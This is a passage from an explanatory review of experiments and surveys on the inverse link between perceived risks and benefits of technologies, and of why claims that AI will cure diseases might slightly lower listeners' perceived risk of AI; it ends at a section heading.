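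Frank and Feldman therefore planned to recruit about 1,000 Americans and have a third of them rate both the risks and the benefits of each item on the list. They could then calculate the correlation across people between the two ratings for each item, including nuclear power and surgery. With 333 people in that group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.15. These correlations would be more informative for an argument about a single technology than anything in the 1978 design.

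They also shortened the list, keeping 14 of the original items and adding four related to COVID-19. They had practical reasons for each choice. For example, they dropped firefighting and police work because these are essential services, and skiing because it is irrelevant to much of the population. But the choices happen to favour an inverse relationship, which would matter for any analysis that pooled the items. In the 2013 averages, the correlation across technologies is −0.28 for the 14 items they kept and +0.51 for the 16 they dropped.

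Fox-Glassman, who also reviewed the plan, was unsure whether the original risk–benefit correlation was real or an artefact, and said that her own study with Weber might have been too small to detect it. She also said that people judge each risk against the others on the list. If so, people may rate AI as less risky when it is listed with biological weapons than when it is listed with bicycles, even though their beliefs about AI are the same.

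### People who disagree about one technology

There is less survey evidence about the correlation across people, and some of it is mixed. *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* (1984) reports a survey in which 159 people rated 15 health-related items. The direction of the relationship between risk and benefit depended on the item. A strong pattern across a long list may therefore not hold for a particular item, so ratings of AI need to be examined separately, as later surveys have done.

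Researchers have also cited a study of self-driving cars as failing to find the inverse relationship. Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars*, surveyed 1,484 people about how they felt when driving an ordinary car and what they thought of self-driving ones. People with more negative feelings about driving perceived both more risk and more benefit in self-driving cars. Under the simplest version of the affect heuristic, a bad feeling would raise perceived risk and lower perceived benefit.

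However, the feeling was about a different technology. Somebody who hates driving in heavy traffic has a good reason to want a car that drives itself, and may also be more nervous about accidents of any kind. The result shows that one feeling can raise both ratings, but it doesn't establish whether people who saw more benefit in self-driving cars generally saw less risk. Raue and colleagues also found that feelings of control were inversely related to risk and benefit perception, which they considered consistent with the affect heuristic. The study complicates the simplest version of the theory, but it is weak evidence against the claim that people who see more benefit in a technology tend to see less risk in it.

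### Cause, direction and the meaning of "risky"

A strong negative correlation across people between AI's perceived risks and benefits could mislead a researcher even if trust in AI companies didn't explain it, because the influence might run from risk to benefit. People might start by worrying about AI's dangers and then discount its benefits, in which case telling them about cures might not reassure them.

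It is also somewhat unclear what a risk rating measures. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had collected from 175 people in 1978 and 1979. The questionnaire defined risk as the risk of dying across American society as a whole, so how enjoyable or profitable something was should not have affected the ratings.

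Gregory and Mendelsohn used regression on the average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities to see which features predicted perceived risk. Threats to future generations and the expected number of deaths had the largest effects. With these and two other features of the risk held constant, an item that gave people one standard deviation more pleasure was 0.19 standard deviations lower in perceived risk. Economic benefits had a slightly smaller effect in the same direction. The effect of pleasure was much stronger for technologies than for products and activities.

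They concluded that people had given net ratings, in which "risky" meant something like "likely to leave us worse off". The researchers in the 1978 study had asked people not to do this, but Bjørn Sætrevik notes in *Peer review for PCI RR of "Revisiting and updating the risk-benefits link"* (2022) that they discussed whether participants had understood the instructions.

Some of the apparent effect of pleasure on perceived risk in Gregory and Mendelsohn's regression could be an effect of control. They left out a rating of how far people can control each risk, even though they thought control was likely to affect perceived risk. People often do enjoyable things by choice and feel able to avoid accidents while doing them. In the 2013 survey, participants rated control at 5.6 out of 7 for swimming and 5.1 for skiing, but 2.2 for nuclear power.

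If people do give net ratings, though, a change in reported risk can be misleading. Suppose someone privately rates AI's danger at 5 but reports that number minus a quarter of their benefit rating. If an article about cures raises their benefit rating from 2 to 6, their reported risk falls from 4.5 to 3.5. Their private estimate of the danger is still 5, even though they appear less worried.

Based on their result, Gregory and Mendelsohn suggested that supporters of a hazardous technology might draw attention to its benefits instead of relying only on arguments that its risks are small. They expected this to work better for some technologies than for others. To test whether it works at all, researchers have to vary what people hear about the benefits and measure whether their risk ratings change.

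## Experiments that change one judgment and measure the other

In a large replication published in 2021, people who had read that a technology was very useful rated its risk about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than people who had read that it was not. Texts about risk had a much larger effect on perceived benefit.

### Texts about one side only

The design comes from the second of two studies in a 2000 paper by Finucane and colleagues. Students at the University of Oregon rated how beneficial and how risky nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives were for American society, on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student read only one kind of text: high benefit, low benefit, high risk or low risk. Students who read about benefits were told in the instructions that the technologies also had risks, but that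 the texts would not cover them.

Students in the high-benefit group read that nuclear power doesn't depend on dwindling fossil fuels or imported oil and could meet a growing country's demand for electricity. The low-benefit group read that it supplied only a small share of the nation's electricity and that solar power, wind and energy saving could eventually replace it. The low-risk group read about on-site federal regulators and an accident rate comparable with that of other ways of producing electricity. The high-risk group read about Chernobyl and about waste that would need guarding for thousands of years.

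Readers of the high-benefit text learned that nuclear power already produces a substantial proportion of American electricity. They could not work out from the text how likely a reactor is to melt down, but they might reasonably have inferred that something so widely used had not caused many disasters. A small fall in perceived risk after reading it would therefore not necessarily be a mistake.

The averages mostly moved as Finucane and colleagues predicted. For example, after students read the low-risk text on nuclear power, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Only two of the 12 combinations of text and technology went against the prediction, the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and on food preservatives.

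The paper gives the number of students as 213 in one place and 219 in another. The four groups add up to 219, and the paper's percentages for individual students also fit that total. Slovic, Finucane and Alhakami (2009), in *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, deposited the data in a research archive, so somebody with access could check the number. The discrepancy makes no practical difference to the results.

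Each of the 219 students read about three technologies, which gave 657 chances for a text to change a rating. The text worked as intended in 331 cases (50%); for example, a high-benefit text raised perceived benefit, or a low-risk text lowered perceived risk. In 33% of cases the student gave the same rating as before, and in 16% the rating moved in the opposite direction. The texts worked as intended most often for natural gas (57%) and least often for nuclear power (45%).

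What happened to the other rating depended on whether the text had worked:

| Effect on the rating the text addressed | Cases | Other rating moved as predicted | Moved the opposite way | Did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked as intended | 331 | 45% | 23% | 31% |
| No change | 218 | 20% | 15% | 64% |
| Moved the wrong way | 108 | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| All cases | 657 | 34% | 22% | 44% |

If students had just been a little inconsistent in their ratings, the other rating should have moved up about as often as down. When the text worked, the other rating moved in the predicted direction about twice as often as in the opposite direction, so there was some spillover. But it moved as predicted in less than half of these cases. The text worked and the other rating moved as predicted in about 149 of the 657 cases, or 23%.

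The 45% may also overestimate the texts' effect, because it comes only from cases selected for having changed in the right direction. Suppose a student in the high-benefit group happened to feel better about natural gas the second time, for reasons unrelated to the text, and so raised their benefit rating and lowered their risk rating. The higher benefit rating would count as a success for the text, and the lower risk rating would count as spillover. The bottom row of the table avoids this problem because it includes everybody. There the predicted direction leads by only 12 percentage points, 34% to 22%.

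These percentages also combine all four kinds of text. For benefit claims, the relevant result is how the benefit texts affected perceived risk, and the original study was too small to measure that well.

### The size of the effect, and its direction

Efendic and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more people. Two teams collected data separately, one from Americans and one from people in Britain, using the original texts and preregistered plans. After exclusions, they analyzed the answers of 1,552 people, with 776 from each country. The average changes in the rating that each text did *not* address were as follows:

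| Text | Rating it did not address | Average change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 | 0.05 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 | 0.06 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 | 0.05 |

Three of the four changes are in the direction that Finucane and colleagues predicted. The exception is again the low-benefit text, which should have made the technologies seem riskier, but risk ratings fell slightly. Readers did take in the text, because they lowered their benefit ratings considerably.

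For benefit claims, the most useful number is the difference between the first two rows, 0.62 − 0.14 = 0.48 points. Both groups answered the same questions twice and read texts on the same subject, differing only in whether the text praised the technology's usefulness or played it down. With a standard error of 0.05 for each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.62 (perhaps a little wider, since each person contributed three ratings). The corresponding difference for the texts about risk is 1.01 + 0.74 = 1.75 points of perceived benefit, more than three times as large.

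One possible reason for the asymmetry is that the texts about risk were simply more persuasive. They were, but not by enough. In the statistical model that Efendic and colleagues fitted, which adjusts for people's first ratings, the high- and low-risk texts produced a difference of about 2.8 points in perceived risk, and the high- and low-benefit texts a difference of about 2.3 points in perceived benefit. Dividing the spillover by these figures gives

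- texts about benefit: 0.48/2.3, or about 0.2 points of perceived risk for each point of perceived benefit;
- texts about risk: 1.75/2.8, or about 0.6 points of perceived benefit for each point of perceived risk.

People were therefore much readier to conclude that a risky technology was not beneficial than that a beneficial one was not risky.

Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable. Learning that nuclear waste will need guarding for thousands of years is a reason to think nuclear power does society less good overall, but learning that nuclear power reduces oil imports is not a comparable reason to think a meltdown is less likely. The phrase "to US society as a whole" in the question about benefit could have encouraged this reasoning. But the British participants saw a question without that phrase, and Efendic and colleagues found no evidence that the two samples gave different results.

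Efendic and colleagues suggest two other reasons why perceived risk didn't rise after the low-benefit text. Learning that a technology is not much use may provoke too little feeling to affect perceived risk. Or people may know that, as Finucane and colleagues argued, useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. If the second were right, though, the high-benefit text should have made people slightly more worried, and it made them less worried.

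In the same model, changing the text from high risk to low risk lowered perceived risk by about 2.8 points, while changing it from low benefit to high benefit lowered perceived risk by 0.48, about a sixth as much. With texts like these, a company that wanted people to worry less about its technology would have done far better to argue directly that the technology was safe. Benefit claims could still matter in public debate if they are much more common than safety claims, or easier to believe. The experiment can't show how the effect builds up over many messages, because each person read only one text per technology and gave the second set of ratings straight afterwards. It also can't show whether a half-point drop matters, since neither study collected estimates of the probability of any particular harm.

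### The missing group

Everyone in both experiments read a text between the two sets of ratings, so neither experiment can show how much the ratings would have changed anyway. People might find a technology less worrying the second time they think about it, or after reading any calm paragraph about it.

Suppose that these general influences change risk ratings by an amount c in both benefit groups. Suppose also that the high-benefit text lowers the ratings by a further amount s, and that the low-benefit text raises them by the same amount. Then

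c − s = −0.62 and c + s = −0.14.

Adding the two equations gives c = −0.38, and subtracting them gives s = 0.24. On these assumptions, more than half of the fall in perceived risk after the high-benefit text was not caused by the benefits it described.

If instead the low-benefit text had no effect of its own, c is −0.14 and the high-benefit text lowered perceived risk by 0.48. The high-benefit text accounts for the full 0.62 only if c is zero, which would mean that the low-benefit text also lowered perceived risk slightly. The difference of 0.48 between the groups is the same in every case, because c cancels out. But it compares the high-benefit group with people who read that the technology was of little use, whereas most people who don't hear a speech about AI curing cancer hear nothing on the subject. Compared with reading nothing, the effect of the high-benefit text could be 0.24, 0.48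 or something else.

King and Slovic (2014), in *The Affect Heuristic in Early Judgments of Product Innovations*, showed 42 people three new products, including a tricycle and a dog bowl. They told one group that most people in an earlier study had liked the products, told another that most had disliked them, and told a control group nothing. Everyone then rated the products' risks and benefits on 11-point scales. The average risk rating minus the average benefit rating was −4.38 in the group that heard good news, +0.67 in the group that heard bad news, and −4.04 in the control group. Most of the difference between the first two groups therefore came from the bad news, which the experiment could not have shown without a control group.

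The bad news accounted for 4.7 points of the roughly 5-point gap that King and Slovic found, and the good news for 0.3, which was not statistically significant. Without the control group, they would have seen only the total gap and might have attributed it equally to the good and bad news. The groups had only about 14 people each, so the study might have missed a moderate effect of the good news. The message also contained no information about benefits, but a similar result is possible for benefit claims, especially when people already think well of a technology.

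Larger studies have included a control group, though they weren't designed to measure spillover. Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, randomly assigned 2,097 British adults to read one of four texts about the vaccines or no text. Two of the texts reported that a vaccine had prevented more than 90% of cases in most of the people who took it. People who read them were no less concerned about side effects than the control group. This is weak evidence against spillover, because the texts also described the side effects, and because readers did not think the vaccine was more effective than the control group did, so there was no change in perceived benefit that could affect their concern about side effects.

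In that study, people who read a table of trial results estimated that about 2,660 in every 10,000 vaccinated people would have mild or moderate side effects, compared with about 1,780 in the control group. Their concern about side effects did not rise. People's estimates of how often something happens can evidently change without a change in how worrying they rate it, so experiments that measure only one may miss a change in the other.

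### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants who rate nuclear power, read a paragraph praising it and then see the same questions again can easily guess that the researchers are looking for a change. Some may change their ratings to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. Comparing the high- and low-benefit groups does not remove this problem, because the two groups would guess that the researchers expect different changes.

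Participants guessing at an experiment's purpose would most likely expect a text to change the rating it addresses. They would be less likely to guess that a text about benefits should lower the risk rating, so a demand effect is a less likely explanation for spillover. Efendic and colleagues also excluded participants who could state the hypothesis when asked, but this would not exclude those who had only a vague idea that a positive text called for positive answers.

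Demand effects could also have made the spillover look smaller than it was. Participants read in the instructions that the text would cover only benefits, not risks. Conscientious participants might have taken this as a hint to keep their risk rating the same, which would have been easier if they remembered the number they gave a few minutes earlier.

In another experiment, King and Slovic put about 30 minutes of unrelated tasks between the first ratings and the texts to reduce the role of memory. They asked 150 people about three new products: a wireless charging mat, vaccine strips and a simple GPS device. When a text worked as intended, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 62% of the time and in the opposite direction 17% of the time. Finucane and colleagues had found a weaker effect, with 45% and 23%, so their result probably wasn't just due to people trying to stay consistent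 with ratings they remembered.

There may be more spillover in this case, however, because most people have no settled opinion about vaccine strips, and a text about one side of an unfamiliar product may supply much of what they know. King and Slovic also found that the texts about high benefit were the least effective of the four kinds. They raised perceived benefit in only 43% of cases, whereas the texts about high risk raised perceived risk in 75%. If the same is true of other technologies, praise for a technology may often fail to raise even its perceived benefit.

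### Twelve averages and one reader

Reports of these experiments often lead with a correlation. Finucane and colleagues found −0.75, Efendic and colleagues found −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, and King and Slovic found −0.87. These figures do not mean that a person who comes to see a technology as more beneficial will almost always come to see it as less risky, though readers could easily take them that way.

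Each correlation comes from 12 points, one for each combination of four texts and three technologies. Each point pairs the change in the average rating on the scale that the text addressed with the change on the other scale. The researchers divided each change by its standard error to get a t-value. A strong negative correlation means that when a text raised the average on one scale, the average on the other tended to fall.

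In the replication, each average came from about 194 people per country, so individual variation largely cancelled out. Reporting t-values also makes the effect look stronger, because even a tiny average change has a large t-value if enough people take part.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the spillover. Suppose every text moved the rating it addressed by two points and the other rating by 0.02 points in the opposite direction. The 12 data points would lie on a falling straight line and the correlation would be −1, but the spillover would be too small to matter.

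A correlation of this kind implies little about any one text, as the averages from the replication show. The two "high" texts, which raised the rating they addressed, can be scored +1 and the two "low" texts −1. The other rating changed by −1.01 and −0.62 for the high texts and by +0.74 and −0.14 for the low ones. The correlation between the scores and these changes is −0.85, close to the published figures, even though one low text did not raise the other rating as predicted.

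If the standard errors of 0.05 come from the roughly 1,160 ratings in each condition, the standard deviation of the individual changes was about 1.7 points. The difference of 0.48 between the high- and low-benefit groups is then a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. If the changes also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the high-benefit text will show a larger fall in perceived risk than a randomly chosen reader of the low-benefit text about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference.

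This effect is small for a single reader, but it is enough to change the average opinion of a large audience. A speaker who answers a warning with a benefit claim could therefore make the audience slightly less worried on average while leaving most listeners about as worried as before.

### Judging in a hurry

In their first study, Finucane and colleagues varied how long people had to think and kept the information the same. They asked 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities on a seven-point scale. They randomly assigned 28 students to a limit of 5.2 seconds per item and let the other 26 take as long as they liked. For the students with a limit, a clock on the screen ran from green to red, and when time ran out the computer flashed a warning and beeped until they answered.

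Finucane and colleagues expected hurried students to rely more on their overall feeling about each item, so that their risk and benefit ratings would be more strongly opposed. They calculated the correlation across people for every item. These are some of the results:

| Item | With the time limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic beverages | −0.71 | +0.07 |
| Pesticides | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| Nuclear power plants | −0.30 | −0.07 |
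| Air travel | −0.22 | +0.21 |
| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| **Average of all 23 items** | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. The average correlation within each person also became more negative, but by less, from −0.33 to −0.45. The p-value for this change was 0.05 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. In the more usual two-tailed test it would be about 0.11, which most psychologists would not call significant.

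The correlations across people are also weaker evidence than 19 out of 23 suggests. The same 54 students produced all 23 correlations, so a few unusual people in one group could have shifted many of them at once. Finucane and colleagues compared the two groups item by item and found a significant difference for only five: alcohol, water fluoridation, chemical plants, natural gas and pesticides.

The time limit was also mild. Students without it took about 127 seconds to rate the risks of all 23 items, or 5.5 seconds each, and students with it took about 101 seconds, or 4.4 seconds each. It would be surprising if losing about one second per item tripled the average correlation across people. The clock and the beeping may have mattered more than the lost time, since they could have made the students tense or distracted.

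Among the unhurried students, the average correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk was −0.12, so differences in one accounted for only 1% or 2% of the differences in the other. With the time limit, the figure was about 14%. Finucane and colleagues found that the unhurried correlations were weaker than those in Alhakami and Slovic's earlier study, and suggested that participants in that study had worked quickly because the ratings were part of a longer session. If so, the strength of the inverse relationship in a survey may depend partly on how fast people answer it.

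Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the time-pressure study. Efendic and colleagues repeated only the experiment with texts. The closest thing to a replication is another of King and Slovic's experiments, which made thinking harder in a different way. They asked 150 people to rate new products. One group held a nine-digit number in memory while rating, a second had no extra task, and a third listed and ranked each product's risks and benefits before rating it.

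The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.43 for people remembering a number and −0.42 for people with no extra task, so making it harder to think did not strengthen the relationship. Listing the risks and benefits weakened it to −0.22. King and Slovic interpret this to mean that people normally judge new products by a quick overall impression, so there is little careful thinking for a memory task to disrupt. That may be right, but the results would be the same if ease of thinking had no effect and the instruction to list risks and benefits separately encouraged people to rate them separately.

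In a Swedish survey reported in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) asked 3,228 people about the harms and benefits of vaccination, pesticides, food additives and two uses of gene technology. They also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They expected the people who enjoyed it least to show the strongest inverse relationship, but found the reverse. Among the highest scorers, the correlations between harm and benefit to humans ran from −0.39 for pesticides to −0.60 for vaccination. Among the lowest scorers, all five correlations were positive, between 0.34 and 0.44.

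The positive correlations may arise partly because some people give high answers whatever the question is. The scale for need for cognition has 30 statements, each scored from 1 to 5. Twelve describe enjoying thought and 18 describe disliking it, and the researchers reverse the scores for the 18, so a 4 counts as a 2. A person who chose 4, on the "agree" side of the scale, for every statement without reading it would score 12 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 84, below the low group's cutoff of about 87.5. If the same person also gave high numbers to every question about harm and benefit, they would contribute to a positive correlation. The low group's averages fit this explanation, since they were around 7 out of 11 for both the harm and the benefit of everything from vaccines to pesticides.

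Careless answering can't so easily explain the strong negative correlations among people who enjoy thinking. If people saw beneficial things as safe mainly because they didn't think enough, this group should have shown the weakest negative correlation. But the survey only compared people and did not change how carefully anyone thought, so it doesn't refute the time-pressure result. People who enjoy thinking may also know more about vaccines and pesticides, and may have formed firm opinions for or against them before they saw the questionnaire.

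## Competing explanations of the link

People rate a technology as slightly less risky after reading that it is very useful, but the experiments that found this don't show why. Researchers often cite them as evidence for the affect heuristic, but Efendic and colleagues warn that neither their own replication nor the original study provides direct evidence that a change in feeling produced the change in ratings. They say a more cognitive explanation remains plausible.

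The cause of the link matters for arguments about AI. A listener who thinks catastrophe is less likely only because they feel better about AI has probably made a mistake, but the same conclusion may be reasonable if they have learned something about how developers test AI.

### One listener and five explanations

Suppose a listener rates AI's risk at 7 out of 10, hears the head of an AI company say that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease, and then rates the risk at 6. There are at least five possible explanations for the drop.

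The listener may have used the affect heuristic. According to Slovic and colleagues, the images in a person's mind carry positive or negative markers of varying strength, which together form an "affect pool" that the person consults when making a judgment. The speech adds a pleasant image, perhaps of a grandmother who recognizes her family again. When asked how risky AI is, the listener consults their feelings about AI, which have improved, and gives a lower estimate.

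When asked how risky AI is, people may instead judge whether it is worth having overall. Hearing that AI could cure Alzheimer's would make it seem more worthwhile, so they would give it a lower risk rating even if they thought each particular disaster was as likely as before.

Alternatively, a speech about AI's benefits may increase the listener's trust in the speaker. A listener who finds the speaker competent and well-meaning may expect them both to deliver a promised cure and to prevent accidents. Trust would then raise perceived benefit and lower perceived risk, without either change causing the other.

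A fourth possibility is that listeners are making a reasonable inference. They know that new treatments go through years of testing before doctors can prescribe them, so they assume that an AI able to cure Alzheimer's will have gone through similar testing and is probably safer than they had thought.

Finally, the speech may have changed which examples come to mind. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. After ten minutes of hearing about patients and laboratories, the listener thinks of fewer cases in which AI did harm.

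All five end in the same rating of 6, so researchers have to change something else about the situation to distinguish them:

| Explanation | Result that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | A pleasant film about AI lowers perceived risk even though it contains no information about benefits, developers or testing |
| Net evaluation | Ratings of how "risky" AI is fall, but estimates of the chance of a specific disaster stay the same |
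| Trust | The effect disappears when the same forecast comes from somebody with no part in building or regulating AI |
| Reasonable inference | The effect disappears when listeners learn that nobody has built or tested the system |
| Examples that come to mind | The effect disappears when listeners list harms that AI has caused before they rate its risk |

More than one explanation may be right, even for the same person. Remembering an accident, for example, usually brings a bad feeling with it. Studies so far have only partly tested these predictions, and mostly on topics other than AI.

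### Evidence about feeling

Efendic and colleagues ran an exploratory test of whether a text changes the rating it addresses and that change then alters the other rating. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit if a better feeling or greater trust had changed both ratings at once, because the people whose feelings improved most would show the largest change in both.

Efendic and colleagues also asked their American participants how pleasant they felt at that moment. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit was slightly stronger among people in a pleasant mood, and the researchers suggest that such people rely more on mental shortcuts. An earlier experiment had found a stronger inverse relationship after researchers put people in a bad mood. Supporters of the affect heuristic can explain either result, so neither is a demanding test of it. Few people in the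 replication felt bad, so it provides little evidence about unpleasant moods.

Another problem with surveys is that people may feel bad about a technology because they think it is risky. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* points out that much of the research assumes the opposite, that the bad feeling makes people think the technology is risky.

Some evidence conflicts with the idea that people judge both risks and benefits from a single good or bad feeling. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, found that people rated supposed food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. In another of their studies, people thought amusement-park rides with hard-to-pronounce names were more likely to make them sick, but also more exciting and adventurous. Since people go on such rides for excitement,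 the difficult names raised both the perceived risk and the perceived benefit.

Song and Schwarz explain this by familiarity. They argue that a thing seems new when its name is hard to process, and that new things seem risky. Familiarity might also help explain why people in the replication saw a technology as slightly less risky even after reading texts that played down its usefulness.

Different unpleasant feelings may also affect people's judgments of risk differently. In 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that fear goes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger goes with a sense of certainty and control. They reported that fearful people were pessimistic about their own futures but angry people were optimistic, much like happy people. If feelings about AI work this way, knowing that someone feels bad about AI is not enough to predict how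 risky they think it is.

In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four original studies as a registered report with 780 Americans. Participants answered questionnaires about how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they generally were. They then compared their own chances of 23 life events, such as a heart attack, with those of similar people.

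The theory's predictions held for optimism overall, for optimism about positive events, and for events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous. They did not hold for optimism about negative events, or for people's choice between a safer and a riskier response to a pandemic. They also failed for hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty.

In these data, angrier people are a little more optimistic than others who are equally fearful and happy, whereas fear goes with less optimism. This difference is easy to miss because angry people also tend to be fearful, and the simple correlation between anger and optimism is −0.15. If we put anger, fear and happiness into one regression, using the correlations that Lu and colleagues report, the coefficient is about +0.14 for anger and about −0.20 for fear.

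The original work's fourth study is the most relevant to what causes spillover because it induced emotions in participants to test whether those emotions changed their judgments of risk. Lu and colleagues left that study for later research. Their results concern lasting traits and events in people's own lives, so they don't show that changing someone's feelings about a technology would change how risky they think it is.

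### Overriding the first answer

If people judge risk by their first feeling, those who are good at questioning their first reactions should show a weaker inverse relationship. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this with 41 students at Linköping University in Sweden. The students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

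The students also rated the risks and benefits of 64 activities. Almost all rated the more beneficial activities as less risky, but the correlations ranged from −0.04 for one student to −0.86 for another. Students who solved more of the puzzles tended to have weaker inverse relationships (r = 0.44), and so did students who scored higher on a test of general intelligence (r = 0.47). Working memory and the ability to ignore distractions made little difference.

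After controlling for intelligence, Skagerlund and colleagues report a correlation of 0.32 (p = 0.043) between cognitive reflection and a weaker inverse relationship. With 41 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.57. Recalculating the correlation from the three published correlations gives about 0.29, which would not be statistically significant. Skagerlund and colleagues call the study exploratory and advise caution because of its small size. The much larger Swedish survey of people who enjoy effortful thinking pointed in the opposite direction, although enjoying thinking is different from being good at catching errors.

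Even a firm result would not show that feeling was responsible for the link. The skill that helps someone reject "10 cents" might also help them distinguish "how risky is it?" from "is it worth it?", or look for examples beyond the first few that come to mind.

Risk and benefit ratings are just as strongly opposed when one group rates risk and another rates benefit as when the same people rate both. Skagerlund and colleagues consider this support for the affect heuristic. But the finding also fits other explanations, because people who rate only an activity's risk can still answer with an overall judgment of its risks and benefits, or draw on what they know about how safe useful things usually are.

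### What people mean by "risky"

Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Their ratings of risk and benefit would then be opposed because of what the words mean to them. Even researchers can confuse "risky" with "bad", as Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues showed in *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception* (2008), which examined a widely used scale of perceived risk in business decisions.

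The scale asked people whether a situation was an opportunity or a threat, whether it offered potential for gain or loss, whether it was positive or negative, and how likely it was to succeed. Ganzach and colleagues compare a guaranteed profit of $10 with a 50% chance of winning $100. Only the second involves uncertainty, but most people would see it as the better opportunity, so it would score as less risky on the scale.

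In one of their experiments, 59 business students rated 12 investments. Some used three of the scale's four questions, others rated how risky each investment was, and the rest rated its return. The researchers had chosen the payoffs so that the average payoff was unrelated to the spread between the possible payoffs, which is a standard measure of financial risk. The average correlations within each student were:

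| What students rated | Correlation with average payoff | Correlation with spread of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The scale that is supposed to measure risk | −0.52 | 0.00 |
| "How risky?" | −0.28 | +0.53 |
| Return | +0.53 | +0.13 |

The scale did not measure financial risk. The plain question measured it much better, but students still rated investments with higher average payoffs as less risky (r = −0.28).

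Calling the higher-paying investment less risky looks like a net evaluation, but it could also be sensible. One investment paid $40 or $60 and another paid $120 or $140, so both had a $20 spread. But the students had read that every investment would cost the company something. If the cost was $80, the first investment would always lose money and the second never would.

Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem by stating the possible loss. In it, 36 students rated eight investments. Two of these, for example, each had a one-in-three chance of losing 80,000, but one offered gains of 50,000 or 160,000 and the other offered 130,000 or 240,000. The students' answers to the plain question about risk correlated −0.38 with the average payoff and +0.35 with the size of the loss, so the possible gains affected their risk ratings about as much as the possible loss did. These students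 rated return as well as risk, which may have made them more likely to mix the two.

Ganzach found in 2000 that the correlation between perceived risk and expected return was positive when people judged the risk of financial assets first, and negative when they judged return first. Someone who hears about AI's potential cures and is then asked about its dangers also considers benefit before risk. A fixed feeling about each asset would not explain this effect of order, though thinking about returns first might have changed the feeling.

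The same work compared familiar and unfamiliar assets. For unfamiliar ones, people seemed to derive both risk and return from an overall attitude, so they judged assets with higher returns to be less risky. For familiar ones, they associated higher returns with higher risk, which is the usual pattern in financial markets. Many people are familiar with AI from daily use, but nobody has used a system that can cure Alzheimer's. If the finding about assets applies to AI, people may judge risk and benefit separately for a chatbot but not for an AI far more capable than any they know.

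People's answers also depend on whether the question is about "risk" or about deaths. In Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), *How Do People Judge Risks*, Swiss students compared causes of death. Feelings of dread mattered more, relative to cases the students could recall, when they judged which cause carried the higher risk than when they judged which killed more people. An earlier study that the paper describes found that people gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths but the highest rating of risk.

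### Trust in the people in charge

In a 2000 study of 90 students, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported that people who trusted the authorities regulating a hazard saw less risk and more benefit in it, but only when they felt they knew little about it. This is plausible, since someone who can't judge a pesticide can still judge the people responsible for it.

*Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. For each of 33 items, participants rated the risk, the benefit, their own knowledge and their confidence in the authorities. The items included pesticides, biotechnology and social media, but not AI.

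People saw less risk and more benefit where they trusted the authorities more. The standardized coefficients were −0.16 for risk and +0.16 for benefit, so a rise of one standard deviation in trust went with a change of about a sixth of a standard deviation in each rating.

The claim about knowledge did not replicate. Trust was slightly more strongly related to perceived risk among people who felt well informed (−0.18) than among people who did not (−0.15). Knowledge made no significant difference to the link between trust and perceived benefit. In an analysis they had not preregistered, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered a little more when people felt they had little personal control over a risk (a coefficient of −0.13, compared with −0.10 for people who felt they had high control). Few people feel they control what an AI company builds, so trust could matter more for AI, but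 the difference is small.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the inverse relationship trust could explain. If trust were the only thing connecting the two ratings, the correlation between them would be the product of the two coefficients, or

−0.16 × 0.16 = −0.026.

For comparison, the larger study by Skagerlund and colleagues found an average within-person correlation of −0.50. A single question measures trust imperfectly, but even if half the variation in the answers were noise, the corrected figure would be only about −0.05. Trust in regulators therefore seems too weakly related to both ratings to explain much of the pattern across a long list of hazards.

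Trust could still matter more for a particular technology, such as AI. The relationship between trust and perceived risk varied considerably from item to item, and people may have stronger opinions about the companies building AI than about bicycle regulators.

Existing differences in trust also can't explain the spillover in experiments, because random assignment should spread trusting people about evenly across groups. Trust could be the cause only if the text itself changed it. A speech by the head of an AI company might well do that, but an unsigned paragraph about natural gas is less likely to, so trust is a weak explanation for the effect that Efendic and colleagues found.

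### Examples that come to mind

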